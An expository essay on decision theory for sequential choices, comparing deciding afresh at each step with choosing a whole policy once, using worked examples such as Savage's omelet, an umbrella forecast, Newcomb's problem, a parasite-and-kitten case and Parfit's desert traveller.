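# Treating a whole policy as one decision: decision theory for sequential problems and learning agents

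## Single choices, sequences of choices, and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Most of the theory concerns one-shot decisions, in which the agent makes one choice and the outcome follows. Real problems usually involve a series of choices. A doctor orders a test, reads the result, prescribes a treatment and sees the patient again in a month. Whether the test was worth ordering depends on what the doctor would have done with each possible result.

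An old method turns these sequential problems into one-shot decisions. The agent makes a single choice among many policies, each a rule that gives an action (or probabilities of actions) for every situation it might meet. Some theorists hold that an agent should instead decide afresh at each step, using what it knows by then, while others hold that it should choose the whole policy once and follow it. People who study learning often ask instead how well a learning rule performs over everything it does. In ordinary problems, deciding afresh and choosing the whole policy lead to the same behaviour, but the short proof of this rests on assumptions that do not always hold.

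### The one-shot model

The standard model consists of acts, states and consequences, which Savage (1972, first published in 1954) introduced in *The Foundations of Statistics* with the example of an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that must be used now or wasted. The possible acts are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The possible states are that the egg is good or that it is rotten. Each pairing of an act with a state has a consequence, or outcome. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the five good eggs and leaves no omelet, while using the saucer means having to wash it in either state. For Savage, an act is just a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

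To rank the acts, the agent needs a probability for each state and a number, the utility, for how good each outcome is. The probabilities it assigns before it observes anything are its prior. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

which is the act's utility in each state *s*, weighted by the probability of that state and added up. Savage did not just assume that people should maximise this sum. He showed that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain postulates of consistency will choose as though maximising it.

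Savage's model does not represent time, and he saw that a reader might object that one decision leads to another. If the rotten egg ruins the omelet, for example, the cook has to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage answered that the list of acts had been too short. He would replace "break into bowl" with several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and another that ends with the family at a restaurant. He proposed that "the choice of a policy or plan be regarded as a single decision".

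### How a plan came to count as one choice

Savage pointed his readers to game theory for the technical side of this. According to History of Information, John von Neumann introduced the general concept of a strategy in a 1928 paper on games. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (Von Neumann and Morgenstern, 2007; first published in 1944) treats strategies as the final simplification in the description of a game. Poker has many moves, and each player's move depends on earlier ones. But suppose every player writes down beforehand what to do in each position that could come up. A clerk with these sheets and a pack of cards could then play out the hand without the players. Each player has made a single choice, of a sheet, without seeing the other sheets. Game theorists call this description the strategic or normal form of the game, and the move-by-move description the extensive form.

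Statisticians had a practical reason to like the idea. They held that the design and analysis of an experiment should be planned together, since the value of gathering data depends on what one will do with them. Savage complained that many experimenters thought statistics was only for deciding what to conclude from data they had already collected.

Savage summed up the policy view in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first proverb would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in full detail, and choose one today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He kept the principle, however. He argued that someone who crosses bridges one at a time is still looking before leaping, but in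 a "small world", a problem simplified enough for the principle to apply. He admitted that he had no general criterion for how to simplify the problem.

Theorists have a good reason to state their theories for a single choice, because if a plan is an act, a theory of single acts also covers sequences of choices and policies. They must still specify how to value an act, and they disagree about that even in the one-shot case.

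### Acts that are evidence about the state

In the formula above, the probability of a state does not depend on the act. That is reasonable for the egg, whose condition has nothing to do with what the cook decides, but less obviously right when the state is connected with how the agent chooses. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would take the opaque box alone.

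Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by what one should expect given that it is taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) values it by what it would bring about. If *s* stands for the contents of the opaque box, the two formulas are

EDT: Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars. Under EDT, the expected utility is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the million is already there or not, so taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, whatever probability it gives to the million being there. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

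A problem is Newcomblike when something other than the chosen action, such as a prediction, depends on how the agent chooses. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) model such problems with a hidden state s that influences both the agent's action a and what the agent then observes. On their account, causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) disagree over whether the agent should update its beliefs about s on its own action. EDT uses the updated probability P(s | a), while CDT uses P(s). Where the hidden state and the action are independent, these are equal and the two theories give the same answer. The paper pairs Newcomb's problem with one in which EDT looks worse. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence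 of infection, so EDT advises against it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter think Newcomblike problems are fairly common, since employers guess how trustworthy employees are and a predictor might have access to an AI system's source code. They also develop sequential versions of both theories.

### One problem worked by both methods

In a sequential problem, a history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. A decision tree is a diagram of the problem, with time running from left to right. Squares mark points where the agent chooses, circles mark chance events, and each complete path ends in a payoff.

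The agent can use the tree in two ways. In step-by-step choice, it waits until it reaches a square, then picks the action with the best value given what it knows there. In whole-policy choice, it compares complete policies under the prior, before anything has happened, then follows the best one. That policy is ex ante optimal, meaning best under the prior.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Policies*, illustrates the idea with an umbrella. An agent hears one of three forecasts and then takes the umbrella or leaves it, which makes eight policies. A simpler version with two forecasts is enough here. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Taking the umbrella is worth 70 in rain and 80 in dry weather. Leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 100 in dry weather.

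Choosing a whole policy starts with the probabilities of the four combinations of forecast and weather. A rain forecast followed by rain has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a dry forecast followed by rain has probability 0.06. Dry weather has probability 0.14 with a rain forecast and 0.56 with a dry one. The policy of following the forecast therefore has an expected value of 0.24 × 70 + 0.14 × 80 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 100 = 84. The same method gives the expected values of the other three policies, and it helps to keep the contributions of the two forecasts separate.

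| Policy | From days with a rain forecast | From days with a dry forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 28 | 49 | 77 |
| Never carry | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Follow the forecast | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| Do the opposite | 14 | 49 | 63 |

An agent that chooses step by step waits for the forecast before deciding. A rain forecast has probability 0.38 and raises the probability of rain to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of 73.7, compared with 36.8 for leaving it, so the agent carries it. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain falls to about 0.10. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 79.0 and leaving it 90.3, so the agent leaves it at home. Averaged over the two forecasts, this agent also gets 0.38 × 73.7 + 0.62 × 90.3 = 84. Without a forecast it could get at most 77, so it should be willing to give up as much as 7 units of utility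 to hear one.

### Why the methods agree

The table already contains the argument. Only two numbers can appear in the column for rain forecasts, 28 for carrying and 14 for leaving, and what the policy says about dry forecasts has no effect on either. The best total is the best entry from one column plus the best entry from the other. In symbols, with *o* for the observation and π(o) for what the policy π says to do after it,

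V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · Σₛ P(s | o) · u(π(o), s)

The inner sum is the expected utility of an action given the observation, the same quantity a step-by-step agent uses to choose an action. Each instruction π(o) appears in only one term, and the weight P(o) scales that term without changing which action is best. The agent can therefore maximise each term separately.

Savage made the same argument with a shopper who is unsure whether some grapes are poor, fair or excellent. The shopper may buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds after an observation (tasting a few, say) that has five possible results. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 plans, but the shopper can find the best one by choosing the best amount for each result separately. The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds, going from the least to the most favorable result. It is worth about 1.26 units, compared with 1 for the best purchase without the observation. Savage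 noted that if an observation has probability zero, the action planned for it doesn't affect the plan's value. An ex ante optimal policy can therefore contain foolish instructions for such cases, so the two methods are sure to agree only about situations that the agent thinks it might meet.

With several steps, the agent's earlier actions affect which situations it meets later, and the argument needs one more move. The probability that a policy produces a complete history *h* is a product over steps,

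P(h | π) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where the first factor is the policy's choice of action and the second is the world's response. Take any partial history *g* that the policy might reach. The policy's value then divides into two parts:

V(π) = P(g | π) · V(π | g) + (the value from histories that do not pass through g)

Changing the policy's instructions at *g* and afterwards affects only V(π | g). The probability of reaching *g* depends only on earlier instructions, so it doesn't change, and neither does the second part. If an agent at *g* would judge another continuation better, putting it into the policy would raise the value of the whole policy, so the policy could not have been ex ante optimal. Backward induction also produces an ex ante optimal policy. It settles the last choices first, replaces each with the value of its best action, then settles the choices before those,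 and so on back to the start.

Under expected utility, planning in advance is equivalent to choosing on arrival. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) credits this result to Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a work from the 1960s, opens with a chapter on "the two basic modes of analysis". Huntley and Troffaes examine how far the equivalence holds for other rules of choice. The property they study is that a choice does not depend on the larger problem around it. Suppose someone plans to turn down scones and then to choose ice cream over cake. If this person were offered only the cake and the ice cream, and had never been offered scones, they should still choose ice cream. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule of choice has this property in every decision tree exactly when planning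 in advance and choosing on arrival are equivalent.

### Five conditions

The derivation used more than it announced. Five things have to be true for it to go through:

1. The agent maximises expected utility under one prior and updates by Bayes' rule.
2. Observations and payoffs depend on the actions taken, and not on what the policy says to do elsewhere.
3. The agent has perfect recall: it remembers all it has observed and done.
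4. The prior is adequate, and the agent has finished its calculation before the first act.
5. The policy that the agent chose is the one that it carries out.

The value can be written as a weighted sum only because Condition 1 holds. Bayes' rule turns the joint probability of state and observation into P(o) · P(s | o), and because expected utility is a sum, what happens in one term cannot change the ranking of actions in another. Savage's sure-thing principle expresses the same idea without numbers. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, should buy it now. Huntley and Troffaes point out that the equivalence fails without expected utility, partly because a more permissive rule can approve two complete plans but reject every mixture of them. A list of the actions permitted at each decision point cannot express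 that. An agent whose utilities change over time also fails Condition 1.

Condition 2 is why P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) contains no π, and it is easy to violate. Suppose a neighbour can read the agent's policy. If the policy says to leave the umbrella at home when the forecast is rain, the neighbour adds 30 to the agent's utility on days when the forecast is dry. "Never carry" now scores 70 + 0.62 × 30 = 88.6, which beats the 84 from following the forecast. But an agent that decides afresh after hearing a rain forecast still finds carrying worth 73.7 and leaving worth 36.8. It therefore carries, and so gets nothing from the neighbour on dry-forecast days. The agent can no longer maximise the terms of the sum separately, because the instruction for a rain forecast affects two of them. Huntley and Troffaes assume there is no such dependence. Updateless theories, which keep choosing by the prior even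 after observations come in, are meant for such cases.

Condition 3 rules out another way for one instruction to apply to two choices. An agent that cannot tell two of its histories apart must do the same thing in both. The probability that it is in one of them may then depend on its own policy, so it cannot find the best action by taking its beliefs as given. The glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines perfect recall more weakly, requiring only that a player be aware of its own previous decisions. The derivation also requires the agent to remember its observations, because the policy takes the whole history as input.

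Savage's doubts about planning a picnic belong under condition 4. Binmore (2017) draws on them in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* to criticize modern economists. He argues that they treat Bayesian updating as the whole of rational learning, when Savage meant it only for small worlds in which the agent has considered every possible piece of news beforehand and made its opinions consistent. A change of mind that the plan did not foresee would be irrational for an agent that has really done this, but may be sensible for any other. An agent with limited time will think hard about likely events and barely at all about remote ones, and when a remote one happens it "would be foolish not to" think again. Binmore's point seems right, and it is a stronger objection to choosing a whole policy than to deciding afresh at each step. An instruction written for a contingency the agent never properly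 considered is a poor guide once that contingency arises, whereas an agent that decides afresh can at least use the thinking it has done since.

As for condition 5, the formula for P(h | π) assumes that the actions in a history come from the policy. Everitt and colleagues note that when the agent is part of the environment, the environment may modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent takes different actions from the ones it planned. The agent might also modify its own algorithm.

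### The number of policies

Even when all five conditions hold, treating a policy as one decision can make the list of options very long. Consider an agent with two actions, two possible percepts (observations) at each step, and five steps. It makes its first choice before any percept. By the second step it may have seen either of 2 percepts, by the third any of 4 sequences of percepts, by the fourth any of 8, and by the fifth any of 16. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 cases, so there are 2³¹ policies, a little over two billion. With ten steps there are 1,023 cases and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

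These counts leave out the agent's own past actions, which a deterministic policy already fixes. Everitt and colleagues define policies over histories that include those actions. Under that definition, the five-step problem has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 cases and 2³⁴¹ policies, though many of these policies differ only in what they prescribe after actions they never take.

The textbook says that listing the policies and looking for the best would be very inefficient. Backward induction is far more efficient because it treats each decision point as a separate small problem. It compares two actions at each of the 341 decision points in the five-step tree, which makes 341 comparisons, and the ten-step tree needs 349,525. The number of comparisons still grows exponentially, but a computer can make 349,525 of them in well under a second.

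## The first view: decide afresh at each step

An agent that decides afresh at each step may still have a plan. It treats the plan as a forecast of what it will want to do, and drops the plan if the forecast turns out wrong.

### The case for deciding afresh

The main reason for this view is that an agent can only choose what it does now. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that an agent should treat its future acts "like the acts of another agent". He compares the agent's situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects can admit that mutual cooperation would have been better, but Schwarz argues that this is no criticism of the player's choice, because one player cannot bring about mutual cooperation. Similarly,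 some other pair of actions for Monday and Tuesday may be better than the pair an agent will take, but on Monday the agent chooses only Monday's action.

The comparison is slightly overstated, because people influence their own later behaviour much more than a stranger's. Buying paint on Monday, for example, makes someone more likely to paint on Tuesday. But a step-by-step agent can count that influence among the effects of buying the paint, so the view can account for this difference.

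An agent should also use what it learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits I. J. Good with a 1967 proof that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. The agent could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done without it, so it cannot expect to do worse by looking. But a policy can also prescribe different actions for different observations, so this argument counts against choosing a whole policy mainly where an observation changes the agent's mind in a way that the policy did not allow for.

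Finally, it is hard to see why having made a plan would itself give an agent a reason to follow it. An agent that still thinks the plan best will follow it without being bound, while one that doesn't would have to choose against its own preferences, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". Some people do care about keeping their commitments. According to the encyclopedia, this concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, where it affects what the person prefers at the time. A step-by-step agent can therefore keep a promise if it values doing so.

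### Backward induction as self-prediction

An agent that decides afresh at each step still has to predict its own later choices, because what an action leads to often depends on them. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who must sail past an island of singing sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail free. He would most like to sail free, hear the song and go home, but he knows that the song will make him want to stay for good. Suppose that, before he sets out, going home freely is worth 10 to him, going home after the humiliation of the mast 8, and staying on the island 0. Once he hears the song, staying is worth 20.

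A naive Ulysses assumes that he can carry out any sequence of choices. He picks the one worth 10, sails free and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses starts with the last choice and predicts it from the preferences he will have by then. He sees that if he sails free, he will stay on the island. He values that result by his present preferences, at 0, so he chooses the mast. If he gave himself a probability *p* of resisting the song, sailing free would be worth 10*p*, and he should sail free only if *p* were above 0.8.

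Backward induction extends this reasoning to a whole decision tree, working from the last choices to the first. At each point the agent predicts what it will do, which may differ from what it would now like to do at that point. Under the five conditions that make the two methods equivalent, the agent will later want to do what it would have planned earlier, so the predicted choices are also the best plan. Ulysses's preferences change, so backward induction gets him 8, while a plan he could stick to would have got him 10.

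The procedure doesn't specify how to value a single action, so an agent can combine it with either EDT or CDT. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the question of what an agent should suppose when it considers an action from the question of how its choices at different times should fit together.

### An agent inside its environment

Everitt and colleagues combined backward induction with both theories. Their agent takes an action, receives an observation that carries some utility, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. They fix the agent's lifetime because a moving horizon, such as always looking ten steps ahead, can by itself make an agent change its mind.

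The hidden state *s*, such as the contents of Newcomb's opaque box or whether the agent in the kitten problem is infected, stays the same throughout. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. In this one, arrows run from *s* to every action and every observation, and from each action and observation to everything that comes later. The joint probability of a hidden state and a history is therefore

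P(s, h) = P(s) · Πₜ P(aₜ | s, hₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | s, hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The factor for aₜ is the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, given the hidden state. The forecast might be that infected agents usually pet kittens. It has to give every action a nonzero probability, even those the agent will never take, because an EDT agent conditions on each action it considers. So the agent's model treats its own actions as uncertain even though its policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

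This formulation of CDT uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operation do(a) sets the action to *a* and deletes the arrows into it, which removes the factor P(a | s, h) from the product. The action keeps its effects but no longer provides evidence about *s*.

### Three ways to value an action

Let V(h, a) be the value of taking action *a* after history *h*. Everitt and colleagues define it in three ways:

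Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) · [u(o) + V(hao)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, a, π₊) · [u(o) + V(hao)]

Causal: V(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, do(a)) · [u(o) + V(hao)]

Here *hao* is the history *h* extended by *a* and *o*, and V(hao) is the value of whatever the policy prescribes there, or zero once the agent's lifetime is over. The symbol π₊ stands for everything the policy prescribes after the present step. Each definition is recursive, since it uses itself one step later. All three theories prescribe a policy only if the policy's action has the highest value after every possible history. This requirement is backward induction, and it makes each theory, including the policy-evidential one, a form of step-by-step choice.

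EDT treats actions as evidence. It has two versions because an agent that plans ahead can take its evidence either from its next action or from everything it would do from now on. Everitt and colleagues describe these as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". The difference matters because later actions also depend on *s*. If infected agents tend to pet kittens, an agent that expects to refuse a kitten tomorrow may have some evidence today that it is healthy.

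CDT does not split in this way, which Everitt and colleagues prove as their Proposition 7. Suppose that a causal agent intervened on its whole remaining policy instead of just its next action. The probability of all the remaining observations would be

Σₛ P(s | h) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | s, hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

with no factors for the actions, because the interventions have removed them. To get the probability of the next observation alone, one adds up over all the later observations. Their factors sum to 1 and drop out. What remains is Σₛ P(s | h) · P(o | s, h, a), which is what intervening on the next action gives by itself. An agent that conditions on its policy keeps the factors P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ₋₁). Those vary with *s*, so they do not drop out.

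The proposition "Policy-Causal = Action-Causal" covers only the next observation after a history that has already happened, which is narrower than its title suggests. That history includes the agent's own past actions, and P(s | h) conditions on them as evidence. A causal agent therefore ignores the evidence an action provides while choosing it, then takes that evidence into account one step later. Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* uses this shift to construct problems in which CDT makes a guaranteed loss. Rothfus's *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) proposes a version of CDT without the usual discrepancy between how causalists value present and future acts.

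The causal agent's behaviour can also depend on how the problem is modelled. A modeller can often describe the same probabilities of actions and observations either with a hidden state or as randomness in the environment. Both evidential agents behave the same way under either description. But describing everything as randomness leaves only one possible hidden state, so an action cannot be evidence about it, and the causal agent behaves exactly like the action-evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues regard how to choose between the two descriptions as an open question. This is awkward for CDT, because its advice in Newcomb's problem depends on that choice.

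### The kitten and the doctor

In the one-shot parasite problem, the agent has a 50% chance of being infected. Infection lowers its utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. An EDT agent values petting at −7 and refusing at −2, so it refuses. A CDT agent keeps the probability of infection at 50% whatever it does, so it values petting at −4 and refusing at −5, and pets the kitten.

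The sequential version adds a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. An agent that stays away from the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it meets one only 20% of the time and otherwise just falls ill.

Both evidential agents would refuse the kitten, but they disagree about the doctor. The action-evidential agent conditions only on staying away from the doctor, which is no evidence about the parasite. It assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten and 0.6 to meeting one. Refusing that kitten would lower its probability of infection to 1/21. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so it prefers to pay the 4 for the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its policy of refusing the kitten. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31 and raises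 the value of staying away to about −3.5, so it doesn't go to the doctor. The causal agent would pet the kitten, and it goes to the doctor because it values staying away at −4.4.

The two kinds of EDT condition on different things, but in this example the direction of the effect depends on how the modeller handles a step with nothing to decide. The calculation includes a second yes-or-no action even when no kitten turns up. It gives "no" a probability of one half in that case, though the policy prescribes "no". If "no" were certain there, every agent that fell ill without meeting a kitten would automatically have acted as the policy prescribes. Staying away would then be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor as well.

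### Newcomb with a contract, and with a look inside

Everitt and colleagues also add a first step to Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that costs it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor takes the contract into account and is right 99% of the time. At the start, the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

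The causal agent reasons by backward induction. If it has signed, it will take one box, since the extra $1,000 does not cover the penalty. If it hasn't, it will take both. Signing is worth $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 and refusing is worth $501,000, so it signs. If the predictor had already filled the box, the contract could not affect its contents and the agent would refuse. Both evidential agents know that they will take one box anyway, so they value refusing at $990,000 and keep the $300,000. The causal agent is in much the same position as Ulysses, since it pays to restrict a later self whose choice it can foresee. If it could rewrite its own program, it might get the same benefit for less.

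In another variation, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. There are six policies, with these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
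| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it is indifferent to looking. Both evidential agents refuse to look. Once they had seen the contents, their choice would no longer be evidence about what the boxes contain, and they would take both, getting $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. On these figures, the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid a free look. Good's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes Savage's setting, where an agent's choice is not evidence about the state. So the argument that an agent should use whatever it can learn fails for some of the agents that decide afresh.

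The policy-evidential column also shows why this agent does not make a whole-policy choice. Valued from the start, looking and then taking one box is worth $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. An agent that chose a complete policy by these values and carried it out could do either. The policy-evidential agent can't look and then take one box, because it updates on its history. Once it has seen what is in the box, it prefers to take both. It treats its future policy as evidence, but it never chooses a policy from the prior and sticks to it. For the same reason, it cannot make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character whenever it rains. When the rain came, the strange action would usually not be the best one, so the theory would not have prescribed that policy.

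### Which agent wins

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and report these decisions:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
| Parasite | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
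| Parasite with doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

They judge a theory by whether its agent wins, meaning that it gets the most utility. By that standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly in the parasite problems, so they conclude that neither is the final answer. In the Newcomb problem with looking, they say an agent wins if it is indifferent about looking and then takes one box, which none of the three agents does.

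The standard needs more explanation than Everitt and colleagues give it. One-boxers win Newcomb's problem in that they end up richer on average than two-boxers. By that measure, refusing to pet the kitten wins too, because fewer of the agents that refuse are infected. Petting wins only if we hold the infection fixed, but two-boxing also wins if we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. So anyone who wants to take one box and also pet the kitten needs a reason to treat a prediction differently from a parasite. A plausible reason is that the predictor responds to how the agent decides, whereas the agent would have had the parasite however it decided. Neither EDT nor CDT draws that distinction. Everitt and colleagues add that their causal graphs leave out a related case, in which a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and the link between the two choices is logical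 rather than causal.

Some defenders of EDT deny that it goes wrong in the parasite case. They argue that an infected agent would notice its attraction to the kitten, and that this feeling, or "tickle", already provides whatever evidence petting the kitten would. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023), critics have argued that attempts to reconcile EDT and CDT in this way fail, but a more recent account of deliberation by Huttegger does reconcile them.

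### Preferences over sequences of interventions

The causal agent needs a causal model, and so far the modeller has given it one. Savage's theorem recovered probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove one that also recovers the causal model. Their agent ranks single interventions, such as setting an interest rate, which may be conditional on a test. They show that the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when it acts as though maximising expected utility under some causal model.

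The agent's causal beliefs show up as indifference between actions. Suppose a central bank is indifferent between setting the interest rate at 3% and setting it at 3% while also fixing unemployment at 5%. It then behaves as though the interest rate alone would bring unemployment to 5%. But the bank might be indifferent because it doesn't care about unemployment, so preferences don't always determine a unique causal model. One of the axioms is quite demanding because it implies that the agent is certain of the causal equations and uncertain only about background conditions.

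Sequences of actions are much harder, at least in a different kind of causal model. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis analysed claims of the form "if A were true, B would be true" by asking whether B holds in the closest possible world where A does. In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), Adam Bjorndahl and Joseph Halpern applied this idea to one-step actions that an agent knows only by description. For example, "set the minimum wage to $15" doesn't specify whether businesses will close. Their theorem therefore constructs a selection function as well as probabilities and utilities. This function picks which of the many worlds with a $15 minimum wage the action would bring about.

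Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, extended the theorem to sequences of any length, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers. A complete description of the present determines the result of any test the agent makes now, but not of tests made after the first action has changed things. Each state in their construction therefore includes a ranking of the possible situations by closeness, and a further ranking from every situation the agent could reach. Two yes-or-no facts give four situations and 24 ways to rank them, which makes 96 trees of rankings for one-step actions, about 32 million for two steps, and a 30-digit number for three. The states also record where a course of action would lead from points the agent never reaches.

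The theorem's main axiom, cancellation, applies to two lists of actions that, from every starting situation, prescribe the same things the same number of times overall. If the agent finds every action but the last in one list at least as good as its counterpart in the other, it must find the last one no better than its counterpart. Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that this is not very intuitive. The axiom also implies that the agent treats logically equivalent descriptions alike, but an agent that hasn't finished reasoning may treat them differently.

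This gives only limited support to deciding afresh, because the agent in the sequential theorem ranks complete programs, with all their later tests and steps, and so makes a single choice among plans. Whether the agent would still want to follow the program halfway through is a separate question, and Halpern and Piermont expect the answer to depend on the type of model. In a model made of equations, setting one variable and then another is the same as setting both at once, so an agent that prefers one unconditional follow-up to another in advance will still prefer it after the first step. In a Lewis-style model, the first action moves the agent to a new world with its own ranking of which worlds are close. The order of actions then matters, and the agent may no longer want the follow-up it had planned. Halpern and Piermont leave the sequential theorem for models made of equations to future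 work.

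## The second view: choose the whole policy once

People who think an agent should choose its whole policy once usually start from cases where others respond to how the agent would act. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller's car breaks down in the desert. The traveller offers the only passing driver a large reward for a lift home, where the money is. But the traveller cannot lie convincingly and decides afresh at each step. Once home, the traveller would have no reason to pay, since the driver could not take back the lift. The driver realises this and leaves without the traveller.

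A traveller who would pay gets the lift. The driver responds to what the traveller would do at home, so on this view the traveller should decide in the desert what to do at home, and then do it.

Edward McClennen defended a view of this kind, which he called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when considering only what lies ahead would lead it to do something else. A resolute Ulysses, if he could manage it, would sail past the sirens untied and receive the payoff of 10. In a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier argued for the narrower view that an agent should keep to a plan as long as it expects to do better by carrying on than it would have done without the plan. The traveller passes this test, because being home and poorer is better than being stuck in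 the desert. Someone whose threat has failed does not, because carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Resolute choice seems to require an earlier plan and the willpower to follow it. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) proposed a rule that requires neither. The paper responds to a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In the puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, where the first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its share of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

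Accepting any one piece adds to Eve's utility, whatever she does about the others, and cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her at 0. The five conditions can all hold here, but the equivalence between the two methods also requires a best policy and a last choice from which backward induction can start. Eve has no last choice, and she has no best policy either, since taking the first *n* pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and taking one more is always better.

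Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself in advance and see no fault in her decision theory. Meacham answers that an Eve who could bind herself would face a different problem, with more options. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody excuses a bad decision rule on the ground that an omniscient agent would have been fine. The excuse would work if no rule could save an agent that is unable to bind itself. Meacham therefore supplies one that can. Let a comprehensive strategy π assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its cohesive expected utility is

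CoEU(π) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : π) · iu(wᵢ)

where *ic* is the agent's initial credence, *iu* its initial utility, and the *wᵢ* are the ways the world might be. The colon is a placeholder, which a follower of EDT fills with ordinary conditional probability and a follower of CDT with a causal version. At each decision, the agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to it. In effect it does what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever thought about the matter beforehand. Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham lets her use any that comes close enough, and she may stop after a hundred pieces.

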